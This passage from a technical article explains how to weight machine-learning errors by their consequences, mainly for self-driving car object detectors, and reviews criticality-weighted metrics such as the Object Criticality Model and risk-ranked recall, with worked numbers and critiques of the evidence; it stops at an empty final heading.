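# Weighting model errors by their consequences instead of counting them equally

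## Error counts, error costs and when they disagree

Consequence-weighted evaluation scores machine-learning models by penalizing errors more heavily the more harm they could do. Evaluators usually use equal counting instead, in which they compare a model's outputs with the correct answers, count the mistakes of each type and turn the counts into a score. Under equal counting, overlooking a vehicle braking just ahead lowers a self-driving car's score as much as overlooking a parked vehicle far down the road, and a wrong date lowers a language model's score as much as an invented court ruling. To reflect such differences, an evaluator can multiply each error by a number called a consequence weight.

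The idea of weighting errors by their consequences comes partly from cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning for classifiers whose mistakes have unequal consequences. It also comes from car-safety engineers, who rate a hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. The current scores for self-driving cars came later but mostly use neither approach.

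### How detection scores count

A self-driving car's perception system turns camera images and the returns of a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects. Each object is represented by a box with a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score. An evaluator grades the list by comparing it with boxes that human annotators drew around the real objects. The car whose perception is being tested is called the ego vehicle.

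Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, lay out the standard bookkeeping. The evaluator first discards every box whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. A remaining box that lies close enough to a real object is a true positive (TP). A box with no real object near it is a false positive (FP), or phantom, and a real object without a box is a false negative (FN), or miss. Nobody counts true negatives, because a scene holds infinitely many places where a detector rightly reports nothing. Two ratios follow:

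Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If a detector finds 160 of the 200 real objects in a test and also reports 20 objects that aren't there, its precision is 160/180, or 89%, and its recall is 160/200, or 80%. Each further miss lowers recall by half a percentage point, regardless of where the object is or how fast it moves.

Lowering the confidence threshold brings in more real objects and usually more phantoms, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number:

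AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the n-th threshold, so AP is an average of precision in which each threshold is weighted by the recall it adds. Each additional detected object adds 1/N to recall, where N is the number of real objects, and the formula has no term for anything else about that object. A confident phantom lowers precision at more thresholds than a doubtful one, but its location does not affect AP. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that a detector that always reports a phantom directly in front of the ego vehicle gets roughly the same score as one that always reports it 30 metres behind. Ceccarelli and Montecchi compare missing a car on a collision course with missing a car driving away at higher speed, and the usual measures give both misses the same importance.

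Most benchmarks average AP over object classes to get mean average precision (mAP). A widely used one is *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. For each of its ten detection classes, it computes AP four times, accepting boxes whose centres lie within 0.5 metres of the real object's centre the first time, then within 1, 2 and 4 metres.

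Averaging over classes implicitly weights errors. Each class supplies a tenth of mAP, so missing an object from a rare class lowers mAP more than missing one from a common class, even though rarity doesn't measure danger. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar detector, with MonoDIS, which uses only camera images. The two had nearly the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%), but their results differed by class. PointPillars was far better on pedestrians (59.7% AP against 37.0%) and on cars. MonoDIS was better on traffic cones (48.7% against 30.8%) and on bicycles, where PointPillars reached only 1.1%. Because mAP weights classes equally, a point of AP gained on cones offsets a point lost on pedestrians.

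The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds a measure of how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum runs over five average errors: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing. Half the score comes from mAP and half from these errors, each capped at 1. On this score the two detectors no longer tie, with PointPillars at 45.3% and MonoDIS at 38.4%. Nearly all of the gap comes from speed, because the differences in the other four terms roughly cancel. MonoDIS misjudged speeds by 1.55 metres per second on average, so it got no credit for that term. PointPillars had an average speed error of 0.32 and got 0.68 of a possible 1, which added 6.8 points to its NDS.

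Speed matters for driving, so NDS is closer to what a car needs than mAP is. But its five error terms cover only objects that the detector found. A missed object affects NDS only through mAP, with the same weight as before. Philion and colleagues tested this by deleting five vehicles from each scene, chosen by distance in one series and by speed in another. NDS stayed largely the same whichever vehicles they removed. NDS accounts for relevance only through a range limit for each class, which gives objects a weight of one inside the limit and zero beyond it. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses NDS and mAP, over roughly 122,000 in-range objects.

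### From counts to costs

The alternative is to put a price on each type of error and add up the bill. The expected cost of a model is

Expected cost = Σ (frequency of error type) × (cost of error type)

When the only errors are misses and false alarms, the expected cost is the frequency of misses times C_FN plus the frequency of false alarms times C_FP. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) treats expected cost as an evaluation metric, with the frequencies taken from the test data. If both costs are 1, the expected cost equals the error rate, so counting errors equally is also a choice of weights. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, observe that most classification algorithms implicitly weight errors equally. They illustrate why this fails with cancer diagnosis, where a missed tumour can kill the patient and a false alarm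 does far less harm.

Error costs also determine what a system should do when it is unsure. Suppose a detector assigns probability p to a pedestrian being ahead, the car can either brake or drive on, and correct decisions have zero cost.

- Braking is a mistake if the road is empty, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Driving on is a mistake if the pedestrian is real, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

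Braking is the cheaper option when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

At the threshold, the two options have the same expected cost. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the probability of an obstacle is 0.2, braking has an expected cost of 0.8 and driving on has an expected cost of 1.8, so the car should brake even though the road is probably empty. If the two errors were equally costly, the threshold would be 0.5 and the car would drive on. When wrong answers carry a penalty, the same calculation determines whether a language model should guess or abstain.

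Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. He also showed that multiplying all costs by the same positive number doesn't change any decision. Costs of 9 and 1 give the same threshold as costs of 900 and 100, so an evaluator can use the ratio of the costs without putting a price on a human life.

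The rule needs accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, though they still rank cases well. For such classifiers, he recommends finding the threshold by experiment. A detector's confidence score also needs to be checked for accuracy before anyone reads it as a probability.

Elkan advised training a classifier in the ordinary way and applying the costs afterwards, when it makes decisions. A detector that seems poor at a threshold of 0.5 may do well at 0.1. An evaluator comparing two detectors under unequal costs should therefore set each one's threshold for those costs first. Otherwise the result may reflect a badly chosen threshold more than the quality of the detectors.

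So far every miss has counted equally, but in Elkan's credit-card example the cost of an error can depend on the size of the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns it 2%, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. The threshold is lower for the larger payment because the same type of error would lose the bank more. Consequence weighting in perception has the same structure, with the danger an object poses in place of the size of the payment. Elkan wrote in 2001 that research on costs of this kind was only beginning.

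He also warned about an easy bookkeeping mistake. A well-known set of German loan data came with a cost of 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for any correct decision. But a refused loan moves no money, so refusing a good customer should cost the same as refusing a bad one. Suppose the bank gains 1 unit by accepting a good customer and loses 5 by accepting a bad one. If it accepts one of each and refuses one of each, it loses 4 units. If it accepts four good customers, it gains 4, a difference of 8. The published costs for these two groups total 6 and 0, a difference of 6. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between two classifiers on the same applicants, because it shifts both totals equally. It does distort comparisons between totals from different groups of applicants, and weighted driving scores carry the same risk when they are compared across datasets.

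### The weight at which two detectors tie

Suppose two detectors run on the same recordings and report the same number of phantom objects. Detector A misses 40 real objects, 5 of them critical, meaning the car needed to detect them to stay out of danger. Detector B misses 60, 1 of them critical. Detector A is better if all misses count equally.

Suppose an ordinary miss has a weight of 1 and a critical miss has a weight of w. Detector A has 35 ordinary misses and 5 critical ones, so its weighted total is 35 + 5w. Detector B has 59 ordinary misses and 1 critical one, so its weighted total is 59 + w. The totals are equal when 4w = 24, or w = 6.

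| Cost of a critical miss | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | A |
| 3 | 50 | 62 | A |
| 6 | 65 | 65 | tie |
| 10 | 85 | 69 | B |
| 50 | 285 | 109 | B |

The break-even weight is the weight at which two models score the same, here 6. It equals the number of extra ordinary misses that B makes (here 24) divided by the number of critical misses that B avoids (here 4). As w rises past 6, the better-scoring model switches from A to B. A switch like this, caused by a change in the weights, is called a rank reversal.

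The break-even weight lets a team choose between models without agreeing on an exact value of w. A safety team that cannot agree whether a critical miss is 20 or 200 times as bad as an ordinary one can still agree that it is more than 6 times as bad, which is enough to pick B. Cost curves and net benefit extend the comparison to a range of weights. The ranking can reverse only if each model makes fewer errors of one type. If B had also missed 5 critical objects, A would have come out ahead at every weight.

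The comparison is sensitive to how the few critical errors are labelled. If an annotator relabels one of A's five critical misses as ordinary, the totals become 36 + 4w and 59 + w, and the break-even weight rises from 6 to about 7.7. If three of the five are relabelled, it rises to 21. The 100 misses in the example provide much less information about the ranking than you would expect from their number, because the outcome depends on the six critical ones and on who labelled them. Any weighted score in which a few rare errors carry most of the weight has this problem, and larger weights make it worse.

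### What goes into a weight

A consequence weight should reflect the expected harm from an error, which is the probability that the error leads to harm multiplied by the severity of that harm. If one error causes a death once in 10,000 occurrences and another dents a bumper once in 10, they deserve the same weight only if a death is exactly 1,000 times as bad as a dent. Evidence can in principle settle how often each error causes harm, but how much worse a death is than a dent is a value judgement.

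Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard on three separate scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the probability of being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability, the chance that the people involved can still prevent the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, or into "QM" (quality management) for hazards that need no special safety measures. The result depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM.

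A hazard that could cause a severe crash can still get a lower level if the driver can control it. Analysts for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, rated systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane. For cars that also control their own speed, they assigned level B to steering too weak to keep the car in its lane if the driver is paying attention, and level D if the driver is not. A crash would be just as severe in either case, but an attentive driver can steer back. For cars that drive themselves without a human fallback, the analysts always used C3, the rating for hazards that are hardest to control.

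Exposure and controllability are harder to establish than severity. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, points out that experts often have to estimate probabilities for new systems subjectively, which people do badly for rare events. She concludes that severity can serve as the only measure where valid probabilities are lacking, which means assuming that the harm is certain. That is a cautious rule for setting one system's safety requirements, but it would be a poor one for comparing detectors, because missing a pedestrian on the far pavement would again count the same as missing one in front of the bumper.

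Evaluators cannot simply use the ASIL as a weight, for two further reasons. First, the levels are ordered classes with no defined ratio between a level A hazard and a level D hazard, and a weighted score needs that ratio. Second, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the hazard ratings, covers malfunctions and excludes the nominal performance of a system. A detector that runs as designed but misses a cyclist falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), which covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance.

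*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception system misclassifies an unsuitable road as suitable, the driver lets go at the wrong moment. This hazard rated only QM under ISO 26262, but a separate analysis under ISO 21448 rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which was high enough to require a further risk assessment. This error is a false positive, so reserving high weights for misses would be a mistake.

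Criticality, as used in the two-detector example, is how much it matters that the car detects a particular object in a given traffic scene. A pedestrian on the crossing is critical, for example, but no longer is once the car has passed. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, report that no standard definition exists, and they had to construct their own labels for a set of simulated accidents. They compared those labels with time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Of the pedestrians that time-to-collision flagged, 99% were critical (its precision), but it flagged only 3% of the critical ones (its recall). The definition of criticality can therefore greatly affect how many of a detector's misses count as critical,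 which in turn changes the break-even weight.

A weight can also reflect either the harm an error could have caused (potential consequence) or the harm it did cause (realised consequence). If a car fails to detect a child at the kerb who then stays on the pavement, the potential harm is grave even though no harm was realised. Likewise, an invented court ruling does no damage if a lawyer checks the citation and removes it. Realised harm is firmer evidence, but serious accidents are rare and depend heavily on luck, so a score based on it would need an enormous number of miles to distinguish two detectors. It is not available at all on recorded data such as nuScenes, because the car has already driven its route and nothing a detector misses afterwards can make it crash.

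## Weighting missed objects by distance, path and time to collision

The annotations in a recorded dataset give every object's position and velocity, so an evaluator can estimate which objects the car most needed to detect. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's formula, the Object Criticality Model, gives each object a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher if the object is close, if its path will pass near the car and if it will get there soon. They then compute precision and recall by adding up these weights instead of counting objects. They say earlier safety scores sorted objects into classes of collision risk or marked out zones where a detector must not miss anything, but still counted every hit or miss equally.

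### The closest point of approach

The calculation starts by subtracting the ego vehicle's velocity from the object's. The result is the relative velocity, which describes how the object moves as seen from the ego vehicle. As long as neither changes speed or direction, the object moves in a straight line relative to the ego vehicle. The closest point of approach is the point on that line nearest to the ego vehicle.

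The model needs three quantities:

- d, the current distance between the object and the ego vehicle
- r, the passing distance, which is how far the closest point is from the ego vehicle
- Δt, the time the object needs to reach the closest point

The line from the ego vehicle to the closest point meets the object's path at a right angle. Pythagoras' theorem therefore gives the distance the object still has to travel, and dividing by the relative speed gives the time:

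Δt = √(d² − r²) / relative speed

For example, the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second, and a car 9.8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side drives the same way at 5.1 metres per second. The car is 10 metres away. At a relative speed of 4.9 metres per second, the ego vehicle will draw level with it in 2 seconds, with 2 metres between their centres. If both are 1.8 metres wide, the gap between them will be 20 centimetres.

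Ceccarelli and Montecchi leave out acceleration because the calculation would greatly amplify any error in estimating it. As a result, the model does not account for upcoming manoeuvres. If an oncoming car is about to turn across the ego vehicle's lane, its weight still depends on its current straight path.

### Three scores and one weight

Each quantity gets a score from the same formula:

Score = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²)

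Here x is the quantity and Z is a limit that the evaluator chooses. The score is 1 when x is zero and falls to 0 when x reaches the limit. Because the curve is a parabola, the score falls slowly at first and faster near the limit, so an object at half the limit still scores 0.75. The distance score κd uses d and a distance limit, the passing-distance score κr uses r and its own limit, and the time score κt uses Δt and a time limit. The weight κ combines them:

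κ = 1 − (1 − κd) × (1 − κr) × (1 − κt)

Ceccarelli and Montecchi wanted a weight that is 0 when all three scores are 0, is 1 when any score is 1, and rises whenever any score rises. Their formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, but they state that their weights are not probabilities.

The table applies the formula to two objects, with limits of 20 metres for distance, 20 metres for passing distance and 8 seconds for time. The near object is the slower car from the example above.

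| | Near object | Far object |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 10 m, score 0.75 | 18 m, score 0.19 |
| Passing distance | 2 m, score 0.99 | 15 m, score 0.44 |
| Time to closest point | 2 s, score 0.94 | 6 s, score 0.44 |
| Weight κ | 1.00 | 0.74 |

For the near object, κ is 1 − 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.0625, which is just under 1. For the far object, it is 1 − 0.81 × 0.5625 × 0.5625, or 0.74.

The far object has all three scores below 0.5 and will never come within 15 metres, yet missing it gets three quarters of the weight of missing a car that the ego vehicle is about to brush past. The combination rule causes most of this. Averaging the same three scores would give weights of 0.89 for the car and 0.36 for the far object, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.3. Multiplying them would give 0.70 and 0.04, a ratio of 19. Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose their rule for its formal properties, without comparing it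 with how much harm such misses cause.

The weight can never be lower than the highest of the three scores, so one high score is enough to make it high. For example, when the ego vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second, a parked car 45 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of its path has a distance score of 0, a passing-distance score of 0.98 and a time score of 0.68, for a weight of 0.99. A parked car far down the road is the standard example of an object that should count for little, but under these limits it counts almost as much as any object can. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's illustrations include a line of cars driving straight past the ego vehicle's right side, with passing-distance scores close to 1.

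A car directly ahead at the same speed has the opposite problem. Its relative velocity is zero, so no closest point exists and the model sets the passing-distance and time scores to 0. At 15 metres, that leaves a weight of 0.44. If the car is just 0.1 metres per second slower, it is on a collision course with the ego vehicle, so its passing distance is 0 and its weight jumps to 1. Speed estimates from PointPillars, the lidar detector in the nuScenes comparison, were off by 0.32 metres per second on average, so an ordinary measurement error can more than double the weight calculated from its output.

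The distance score at least keeps such a car from being ignored altogether. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, note that time-to-collision is infinite for a car a few metres ahead at equal speed, so a score based on it alone would rate that car as harmless. They recommend pairing a time-based measure with a distance-based one and calling an object critical if either flags it, which follows the same logic as Ceccarelli and Montecchi's rule. But in their later work on pedestrians and cyclists, Gamerdinger and colleagues found that two common measures flagged nearly every object. For one of their two sets of labels, they called an object critical only if three other measures all flagged it. The choice between requiring any one measure and requiring all of them greatly affects how many objects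 get a high weight.

The weight also ignores what would happen in a collision. A lorry and a bicycle on the same path at the same speed get the same κ. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) object in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that the model records only whether the detector found an object, not how hard the car would have to brake or swerve after a miss.

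### Weighted precision and recall

A detector's estimate of an object's position and velocity differs from the annotation, so a detected object has two weights. The true weight κ comes from the annotation and the predicted weight κ′ from the detector's output. A missed object has only a true weight, and a phantom has only a predicted one. Ceccarelli and Montecchi define:

Safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′ (true positives) / [Σ κ (true positives) + Σ κ (misses)]

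Reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ (true positives) / [Σ κ′ (true positives) + Σ κ′ (phantoms)]

They cap both at 1. If a scene contains only the near and far objects from the table, a detector that finds only one of them has an ordinary recall of 0.5, whichever it finds. If it locates the object correctly, its safety-weighted recall is 0.57 (1.00/1.74) for the near object and 0.43 (0.74/1.74) for the far one. If the scores were multiplied, these values would be 0.95 and 0.05.

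Phantoms, the objects a detector reports that aren't there, have separate weights because a detector could otherwise get a perfect safety score by reporting objects everywhere. Ceccarelli and Montecchi distinguish safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, from reliability, the continuity of correct service. A phantom directly ahead makes the car brake unnecessarily, while one far off to the side probably doesn't affect its driving, so each phantom lowers weighted precision in proportion to how dangerous it would be if it were real. The two researchers suggest that a detector with high weighted precision could be acceptable on a quiet motorway even if its weighted recall is too low for city streets, where cars can approach from almost any angle.

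Mixing true and predicted weights can inflate safety-weighted recall. Suppose two objects each have a true weight of 0.5. A detector misses one and finds the other, but misjudges its speed so badly that the predicted weight is 1. Safety-weighted recall is then 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, a perfect score despite the miss. The same misjudgement halves weighted precision, so the detector is still worse off overall, but recall alone does not measure the share of danger that the detector caught.

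Critical average precision (APcrit) combines the two measures in the same way as ordinary AP:

APcrit = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Rₙ is now safety-weighted recall and Pₙ is reliability-weighted precision at the n-th confidence threshold. The formula has no separate setting for how much worse a missed object is than a phantom object, so an evaluator who thinks overlooking a car is ten times as bad as braking for nothing cannot enter that ratio.

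### The ranking of nine detectors

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested the model on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, about 50 minutes of driving, and scored detectors on cars only. Of the nine detectors they compared, FCOS and PGD use only camera images, and the other seven are variants of PointPillars. They tried distance and passing-distance limits from 5 to 50 metres in steps of 5, and time limits from 2 to 30 seconds in steps of 2. For each of the 1,500 resulting settings (10 × 10 × 15), they compared the detectors' ranking by APcrit with their ranking by ordinary AP.

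The rankings often differed, but how often depended on the nuScenes matching limit (0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres between centres). The ranking changed in 567 settings (38%) at 0.5 metres and in 1,425 (95%) at 4 metres. REG1.6 had the highest AP at all four limits, but SSNREG overtook it in each of the settings that Ceccarelli and Montecchi print.

| Matching limit | Settings (distance, passing distance, time) | AP: REG1.6 | AP: SSNREG | APcrit: REG1.6 | APcrit: SSNREG |
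|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20 m, 20 m, 8 s | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.7895 | 0.7903 |
| 1 m | 20 m, 25 m, 10 s | 0.837 | 0.835 | 0.8769 | 0.8806 |
| 2 m | 10 m, 35 m, 8 s | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.8837 | 0.8912 |
| 4 m | 20 m, 25 m, 4 s | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.9264 | 0.9293 |

This evidence is weaker than it appears from the counts. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say they chose the printed settings from those with the largest differences in ranking, so the table shows an extreme case. Even there, SSNREG leads by only 0.0008 at a matching limit of 0.5 metres and by 0.0075 at most. At 2 metres, REG1.6 drops from first place to fourth, but only 0.0002 separates second place from fourth. The two detectors were also nearly tied under ordinary AP, with REG1.6 ahead by 0.002 to 0.005, so a small change in the weights was enough to reverse their order.

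Ceccarelli and Montecchi also don't give confidence intervals, which would help to tell such margins from noise. The annotated frames are half a second apart and often contain the same cars, so 50 minutes of driving provides much less independent information than the number of frames suggests.

Changing the matching limit alone can alter the ranking about as much as adding criticality weights does. By ordinary AP, the detector REG400 ranks fifth at 0.5 metres and third at 1 metre. In the 567 settings where the weights changed the ranking at 0.5 metres, only two or four places differed, and the printed example shows two swaps between neighbouring detectors.

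The share of settings with a changed ranking is also not the probability that a sensible evaluator would choose a different detector, because neighbouring settings give nearly the same weights and the grid includes combinations that few teams would want. In this test, consequence weighting mattered mainly for detectors that were already hard to tell apart. At 0.5 metres, the two camera detectors had an AP of 0.118 and 0.172, against at least 0.677 for the others, and they stayed in the last two places in all 1,500 settings.

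SSNREG's lead at all four matching limits hints that it is relatively better at finding cars that matter. But the four comparisons use the same recordings, and the researchers chose the settings because they produced reversals. Based on these numbers, a team could reasonably treat the two detectors as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as speed.

### No setting is known to be right

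Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise teams to choose the limits from the requirements of the application and then pick the detector with the highest APcrit at those limits. They don't explain how to derive the limits from the requirements, although the choice greatly affects the weights. With limits of 10 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, the far object from the worked example has a weight of 0 because it lies beyond all three. With limits of 50 metres, 50 metres and 30 seconds, both it and the near object have weights above 0.999. Both settings are in the grid. Wide limits give most nearby traffic a weight close to 1, which makes the score closer to one that counts objects equally.

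A team can't use the score itself to choose the limits, because tuning them for the highest score would make the test easier. For both REG1.6 and the much weaker PGD, APcrit was highest with limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds. Ceccarelli and Montecchi explain that such narrow limits leave only the few most critical cars, and warn that this setting may not be practical.

Outside evidence doesn't narrow the choice of threshold much either. In the literature that Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues reviewed, the time to collision below which an object counts as critical ranges from 1 to 4 seconds.

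The weighted scores can still be useful for a single detector. SSNREG's ordinary precision falls sharply as recall approaches 1, because it finds the last few cars only by also reporting many cars that aren't there. With a matching limit of 1 metre, some settings allow a safety-weighted recall of at least 0.9 together with a reliability-weighted precision above 0.8. A team with independent reasons for choosing one of those settings learns that many of the detector's errors involve objects that the car could get wrong without serious consequences.

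### Does filtering by criticality improve the planned path?

If the weights pick out the objects that matter, a planner should be able to ignore objects with low weights without driving worse. It might even drive better, since irrelevant or non-existent objects can cause needless braking and steering. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested this in two 2024 studies using planning KL-divergence (PKL), a score by Philion and colleagues that compares the paths a planner chooses from the detector's output and from the annotated objects. A PKL of 0 means no difference, and higher values are worse.

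In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tested two detectors. They limited the test to ten randomly selected nuScenes scenes because PKL takes a long time to compute. For each detector, they found the confidence threshold that gave the lowest PKL, then discarded the remaining objects whose predicted criticality was below a second threshold. This second step reduced mean PKL from 78.95 to 43.80 for the lidar detector REG, but only from 4.10 to 4.08 for the camera detector FCOS3D.

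They also tried keeping every object with a high predicted criticality, however low its confidence. This made REG slightly worse, with a mean PKL of 81.36 at best, because the planner now reacted to many phantoms close to the car. It helped in one scene, where REG had detected a bus with a confidence below its threshold of 0.55. Keeping the bus moved the planned path closer to the one based on the annotations. The rule from the previous section explains the mixed result. A miss with worse consequences justifies acting at a lower probability, but ignoring probability would make sense only if phantoms did no harm.

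In October 2024 the same researchers, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, presented a compromise in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*. They raise the confidence threshold for objects of low criticality by multiplying it by a correction factor, and lower it for objects of high criticality by dividing it by the same factor. With a threshold of 0.65 and a factor of 1.3, a low-criticality object needs a confidence above 0.845, while a high-criticality object needs only 0.5. They applied this to six detectors on ten scenes.

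| Detector | Mean PKL, confidence threshold only | Mean PKL, confidence and criticality | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSN | 3.49 | 3.25 | 7% |
| FCOS3D | 4.10 | 3.97 | 3% |
| PGD | 4.78 | 4.62 | 3% |
| SECFPN | 65.56 | 37.11 | 43% |
| POINTP | 78.33 | 40.14 | 49% |
| REG | 78.95 | 42.56 | 46% |

Only detectors whose planned paths were very poor to begin with improved much, and their paths remained far worse than those from SSN and the two camera detectors. For FCOS3D, the median PKL rose from 0.99 to 1.15, although the mean fell. Simply discarding objects of low criticality made SSN's mean and median worse. It also raised the worst PKL in the test for some detectors, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi attribute to the filter removing too many objects in difficult scenes. The compromise beat simple filtering in 28 of 36 comparisons.

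The researchers chose the thresholds in a way that favours the filter. The baseline has one adjustable number, the confidence threshold, while the compromise has six: that threshold, the criticality threshold, the correction factor and the model's three limits. They tuned all of these values on the same ten scenes they used to report the results. Some combinations of values discard almost nothing, so a thorough search should nearly always find a result at least as good as the baseline, even if criticality were useless. Reductions of 3% to 7% are therefore weak evidence. The reductions of more than 40% are harder to explain by tuning alone, but only a test on new scenes, with the thresholds fixed in advance, would show how much of the improvement remains.

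Another, simpler explanation for the large gains is that the filter helps mostly by throwing away bad detections. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied the simple filter to REG, discarding objects that fell below either the confidence threshold or the criticality threshold, the best mean came with limits of 5 metres, 5 metres and 4 seconds. Those limits leave the planner with little more than the vehicles very close to the car. The researchers suggest that the three detectors with large gains are unreliable at longer range. If so, a plain distance cut-off might do as well. They did not report a comparison with one, so the study doesn't show whether the path and time scores contribute anything.

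A lower PKL also doesn't necessarily mean safer driving, since PKL does not distinguish harmless deviations from hazardous ones, as the researchers acknowledge. PKL does not agree closely with their own model either. Of the six detectors, REG had the second-highest criticality-weighted mAP but the worst baseline PKL. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) found only a weak to moderate correlation between the two measures.

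## Weighting by collision severity and by the braking an error would demand

Other researchers have gone beyond the Object Criticality Model and tried to include the consequences of an error. Some estimate how badly a collision would injure the people involved, and others calculate how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of the error. Both groups first need a rule to decide which objects could collide with the car, and much of the result depends on that rule.

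### Sorting objects by whether they could collide

Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort the real objects in a scene into three classes and compute recall separately for each:

- **Imminent risk:** the object and the ego vehicle will collide if both keep their speed and heading.
- **Potential risk:** the two could collide if they braked, accelerated or swerved as hard as possible.
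- **Other:** everything else.

The method looks ahead only for as long as the ego vehicle needs to stop, because over an unlimited time almost any two road users could meet. With maximum braking of 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay of 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 2.2 seconds. For each time t ahead, the method draws a circle with a radius of ½ × 7.5 × t² around the point each vehicle would reach at constant velocity. After 2.2 seconds each circle has a radius of 18 metres, so even two cars on course to be 36 metres apart by then count as a potential collision.

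Reporting recall separately for risky objects and for the rest avoids having to decide how many ordinary misses equal a dangerous one, unless one detector is better on the risky objects and another is better on the rest.

Bansal and colleagues tried the method on 24 sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, another collection of recorded driving. Of the 27,973 labelled objects, 952 (3.4%) posed a potential risk and none posed an imminent risk, the most important class. For all three detectors they tested, recall for the 952 objects followed the same trend as ordinary recall as the confidence threshold changed. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to distance, since nearby objects are both riskier and easier to detect. Lower image resolution reduced ordinary recall more than recall of risky objects, which suggests that a fast, low-resolution detector could serve as an additional safety check.

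The two recalls also used different matching rules. For the risky objects, a detected box only had to cover 80% of the real one, so an oversized box could pass. Ordinary recall used a stricter test that penalises oversized boxes. Part of any gap between the two recalls may therefore come from the matching rules rather than from risk.

In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) sort objects by whether they fall inside a zone around the ego vehicle where a detector must perform well. The zone is complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains only safety-critical objects. The researchers insist on completeness because an incomplete zone hides dangerous misses, whereas an unsound one only makes the test stricter than necessary.

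They argue that earlier rules were incomplete because those rules assumed drivers would behave in particular ways. Two cars that would stay apart if both braked in a straight line can still collide if they swerve towards each other. The objection applies to Bansal and colleagues' imminent class, but less to their potential class, which allows for acceleration in any direction.

Topan and colleagues calculate their zones with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory. They start with every combination of position, heading and speed in which two vehicles overlap. Working backwards in time, they add every earlier combination from which some choice of steering and braking by the two vehicles leads to an overlap. They calculate this once, then look up each object in the stored result.

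In their worked example, a detector must not report a non-existent vehicle that could make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. They already judge an error by the braking it could cause, but only as a pass or a fail. For this purpose, they treat all collisions as equally critical, whatever their speed or severity.

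*Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a 2023 follow-up from NVIDIA, acknowledges that the original zones, though complete, are typically larger than necessary. Restricting the calculation to the manoeuvre the ego vehicle is carrying out made them up to 76% smaller while keeping them complete.

### Grading the collision

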